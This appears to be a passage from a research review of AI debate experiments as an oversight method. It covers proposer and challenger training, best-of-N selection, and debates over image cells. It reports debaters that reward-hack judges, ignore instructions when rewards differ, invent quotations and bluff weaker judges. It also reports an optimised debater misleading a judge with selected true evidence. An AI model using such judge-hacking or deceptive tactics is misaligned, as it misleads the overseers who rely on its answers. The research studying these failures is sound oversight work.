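When the researchers trained a challenger too, the proposer did not develop these habits, although it still took shortcuts. Early in training, the challenger often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did, even though it was instructed to confirm correct solutions. It ended up behaving the same way when it was instead instructed to present the strongest evidence against the solution. Allowing the challenger to agree therefore has little effect if it is not rewarded for agreeing.

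Rewards also overrode the proposer's instructions. When the researchers told the proposer to give wrong answers and hide the error, its accuracy still peaked at about the usual level during training. They call this a mild test because a model that had learned to deceive might be harder to correct than one that had only been told to.

Debate raised the proposer's peak accuracy by only about two points. The researchers calculate a 99.87% probability that debate really had the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same question as independent. The calculation compares pooled results from three baseline runs with those from four debate runs that had different word limits or instructions. The researchers put more weight on what happened after the peak, when accuracy fell in the baseline but held up with debate. On tasks without known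 answers, nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that stays near its peak is safer to use. Debate took longer to reach its peak, partly because only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions.

### Bluffing a weaker judge

The same researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The challenger began to bluff by inventing quotations from the proposer's solution or falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it. When the proposer could reply, it used capital letters and accusations, but the judge was still more reliable with this rebuttal than without it.

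The extra turns had a different effect in the Propose-Critique-Decide runs, where the long version let the challenger agree first and attack later. The challenger spoke last in that version, whereas the proposer spoke last here. Who speaks last may therefore matter more than the number of turns, but neither study changed only the speaking order.

### Selecting from many attempts instead of training

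Training runs are expensive and hard to interpret, so Arcadia Alignment instead chose the best of several attempts, which imitates a debater that has learned what wins. For each question, a model wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. The judge then estimated the probability that a solution was correct after reading a particular critique and rebuttal.

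The method, called best-of-N, has an exact formula. Suppose N attempts are ranked from worst to best by the judge's score, and a debater draws n of them at random, with repeats allowed, and keeps the best. The probability that it keeps the attempt with rank r is

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

If a debater has two attempts and draws from them twice, it keeps the better one 75% of the time. A larger n means stronger optimisation, and researchers can vary n separately for each debater without generating new text.

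The tree below is a made-up example with one correct solution, one wrong solution and two critiques of each. Each number is the judge's probability that the solution is correct.

| | No critique | Critique 1 | Critique 2 | Average over critiques | Challenger picks the better of two draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.625 |
| Wrong solution | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

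The calculation works backwards from the end of the debate:

1. The challenger wants a low score, so with two draws it uses the more damaging critique 75% of the time. For the wrong solution this gives 0.75 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.25.
2. The proposer draws two solutions and keeps the one with the higher score after criticism.
3. Proposer accuracy is the probability that this solution is correct.

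Without a challenger, optimising the proposer lowers its accuracy from 50% to 25%, because it keeps the wrong solution 75% of the time. With an unoptimised challenger, whose critiques count equally, the correct solution has the higher score and accuracy rises to 75%. Optimising the challenger lowers both scores but doesn't change their order, so accuracy stays at 75%.

Optimising the challenger can also do harm. Suppose the correct solution scores 0.9 after one critique and 0.1 after another that is false but convincing, while the wrong solution scores 0.5 and 0.3 after its two critiques. The averages still favour the correct solution, by 0.50 to 0.40. If the challenger picks the more damaging of two draws, the average scores become 0.30 for the correct solution and 0.35 for the wrong one, and the proposer's accuracy falls to 25%. In debates with a rebuttal, the calculation starts with the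 proposer choosing the rebuttal that raises its score most.

Arcadia Alignment applied this method to 28 questions in three domains: programming problems, ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the main debater, and the team chose questions that the model usually failed but sometimes solved. The main judge was the weaker Qwen3.6-35B, which answered only "yes" or "no". The team instructed the challenger not to concede.

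Without a challenger, stronger selection raised accuracy by about 20 points on the puzzles but lowered it on the programming problems, where the proposer won more often with worse programs. Adding a challenger reduced this judge hacking on the programming problems and the proofs. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on the programming problems and the puzzles. On the proofs, it lowered accuracy and made the proposer win more often.

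To check whether debate helped only because it used more text, the team gave the proposer extra room to think, enough to match the longest critique and rebuttal. Debate still did better on the programming problems and puzzles, but the extra thinking did better on the Lean proofs, so whether debate beats longer thinking depends on the task.

### Does the challenger need training?

Optimising the challenger made almost no difference on average, which was the most surprising result. An untrained model told to object provided nearly all of the benefit. Arcadia Alignment had too few questions to detect small effects, so the team does not conclude that training a challenger is useless. Optimisation helped on five of the ten programming problems because, in the stronger critiques, the challenger worked out an input that made the program fail. It hurt on another problem because even the strongest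 critiques contained no such input.

A follow-up analysis posted below the study separates two effects of having many critiques. Averaging the judge's scores across the critiques gives a more reliable estimate of each solution, while picking the most damaging critique makes the challenger more adversarial. Averaging had a large effect, but picking the most damaging critique had little effect except on programming problems with a rebuttal.

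*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* concludes instead that training both sides is essential, because in preliminary runs adding an untrained challenger either didn't improve the proposer or made it worse. The difference in pressure on the proposer could explain why the two studies disagree. Over many updates, a proposer can learn to write solutions that a fixed challenger fails to criticise, while in the best-of-N study the proposer only selects from 50 existing solutions. However, the paper describes its untrained challengers only briefly, and the two studies used different models and tasks. Nobody has yet varied both the challenger's training and the pressure on the proposer in a single experiment.

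### Misleading a judge with true evidence

In text debates, a debater can lie, sound confident or invent a quotation. An experiment with images, also from 2026, rules out all three. The researchers divided small pictures of digits, clothes, animals and vehicles into 36 cells each and showed the judge only four. The debaters could not alter the cells or comment on them, so all the evidence was true and they could mislead the judge only by their choice of cells.

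The judge was a small image classifier trained on randomly chosen cells. In consultancy, the proposer named a label and picked all four cells. In debate, the proposer named a label and picked two cells, and then the challenger picked two to make the judge doubt the label. A program searched every possible choice, so both sides played perfectly against this judge.

The table shows how often the proposer named the correct label. The "averaged" column gives the judge's accuracy when its predictions are averaged over all 58,905 sets of four cells. The researchers also made an altered version of each collection on which a simple linear classifier could do no better than guess.

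| Images | Averaged | Consultancy | Debate | Judge accuracy in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% | 88.8% |
| Digits, altered | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.0% | 72.8% |
| Clothes | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.5% | 76.2% |
| Clothes, altered | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.3% | 62.1% |
| Animals and vehicles | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% | 42.4% |
| Animals and vehicles, altered | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% | 32.2% |

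Perfect selection by the proposer alone was harmful because the proposer could search for the rare set of true cells that made a wrong label look right. When the researchers made the proposer choose less carefully, its labels became more accurate. The challenger prevented most of the damage by choosing half of the cells. Debate was at most 1.8 points better than averaging the judge's opinions, though, and sometimes several points worse. In the follow-up to the best-of-N study, most of the benefit also came from averaging over critiques.

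The judge's accuracy and the proposer's also diverged on the digits. In consultancy, both were right 90.4% of the time. Debate raised the proposer's accuracy to 95.3% but lowered the judge's to 88.8%, because the challenger chose two of the cells to confuse the judge.

The researchers then trained judges on the evidence each protocol produced, so that the judges could learn how debaters choose cells. These judges were much harder to exploit, and debate no longer had a meaningful advantage over consultancy. Judges that could see the proposer's label learned mostly to trust it, while penalising the lies they could detect. Under one rule, the challenger also named a label and could choose the same one as the proposer. Once both sides had named the same label, neither gained anything by showing useful cells, and a judge that could not see the labels did about as well as with random cells. The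 researchers suggest that the challenger should name its label only after both sides have shown their evidence.

These results may depend on the task. Four random cells often reveal something about a picture, but a few random lines from a book rarely answer a question about it. Averaging over random evidence would therefore be a much weaker alternative to debate for questions about books. The image debaters also couldn't use arguments to help the judge reason, which is the main purpose of debate when the debaters are more capable than the judge.

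### How much pressure each experiment applied

The four experiments differ in how far a debater could move from its original behaviour.

| Experiment | What the researchers optimised | Pressure | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose-Critique-Decide | Both debaters | Reinforcement learning | Proposer accuracy and judge accuracy |
| *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* | Both debaters, with limits on critiques | Reinforcement learning | Proposer accuracy and the judge's correlation with the truth |
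| Arcadia Alignment | Each debater separately | Selection, usually the best of 10 | Proposer accuracy |
| Image experiment | The label and the choice of cells | Up to perfect play | Proposer accuracy and judge accuracy |

Choosing the best of 10 attempts can make any particular output at most 10 times as likely as before. A trick that an untrained model uses once in 10,000 attempts would appear in at most one in 1,000 selected outputs. Under reinforcement learning, which has no such limit, impersonation spread to almost every solution. Selection therefore gives an early warning when a judge is easy to hack, but a good result under selection does not show that the judge would stay reliable if debaters were trained against it.

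Perfect play in the image experiment applies the strongest optimisation pressure of the four, but the debaters have very few moves to choose from. It shows how badly selection alone can mislead this judge, but doesn't estimate what a trained language model could achieve with words.

### What would carry over to a single contested claim

None of these experiments asked the judge to rule on a single claim and then used a fixed rule to derive the verdict from that ruling. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* comes closest, because it told the challenger to identify a "single, outcome-changing error" in a few words. In one debate, the proposer had to find the smallest value of an expression that depended on a quantity E. The proposer showed that E must be at least about 3.62 and used that bound to calculate its answer. The challenger objected that E can never equal the bound. The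 judge confirmed this and rightly rejected the proposer's answer of about 15.86, since the true minimum is about 15.97.

However, the judge never worked out the true minimum. It was instructed to judge the final answer, but it decided that one false step made the whole solution wrong. That shortcut worked here, but it would have failed on the earlier sum with two miscounts.

A rule that challengers must contest a single claim would block some of the tricks they learned in training. It would exclude a general complaint that a solution lacks rigour, because that gives the judge no specific claim to rule on. If the challenger had to name its claim at the start, it could not agree first and attack at the end. A program could also catch invented quotations by comparing them with the proposer's text. The rule would not stop a challenger from making a false but convincing objection to a particular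 step. A challenger rewarded only for rejections would still have an incentive to make such objections.

In the image experiment, a judge trained on random cells was easy to mislead with selected ones, which supports the earlier advice to test judges on claims that a trained challenger has picked. Rebuttals and averaging over critiques helped judges who read whole answers, but may not help judges who rule on a single claim.

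Splitting an answer into claims may also reduce accuracy. In runs without a challenger, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* had the proposer write its solution as short numbered steps. Accuracy peaked lower than usual and then fell faster. The researchers suspect that the format took effort away from the mathematics. A challenger might have exposed some of the bad steps, but they did not test numbered steps with a challenger.

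Another of their experiments suggests that the judge limits debate more than the challenger's knowledge does. They trained only the challenger, using the true answers. It learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but made slow progress when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent or too hard to change. A narrower question might make the judge easier to convince, but the judge would still have to recognise a good objection.

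The outcome also depends on exactly what the judge is asked. In one example from Arcadia Alignment, a program was meant to calculate how many steps a random walk needs on average to visit every point of a network. For a centre with two neighbours, the program's formula gives 6. An optimised critique put the correct value at 4, and the judge became certain that the program was wrong. The program and the critique were both wrong. The walk takes one step to reach the first neighbour and an average of four more to reach the other, so the correct value is 5. A correct ruling on the proposer's value of 6 would therefore reject the faulty program, while a correct ruling on the challenger's value of 4 would let the program stand.
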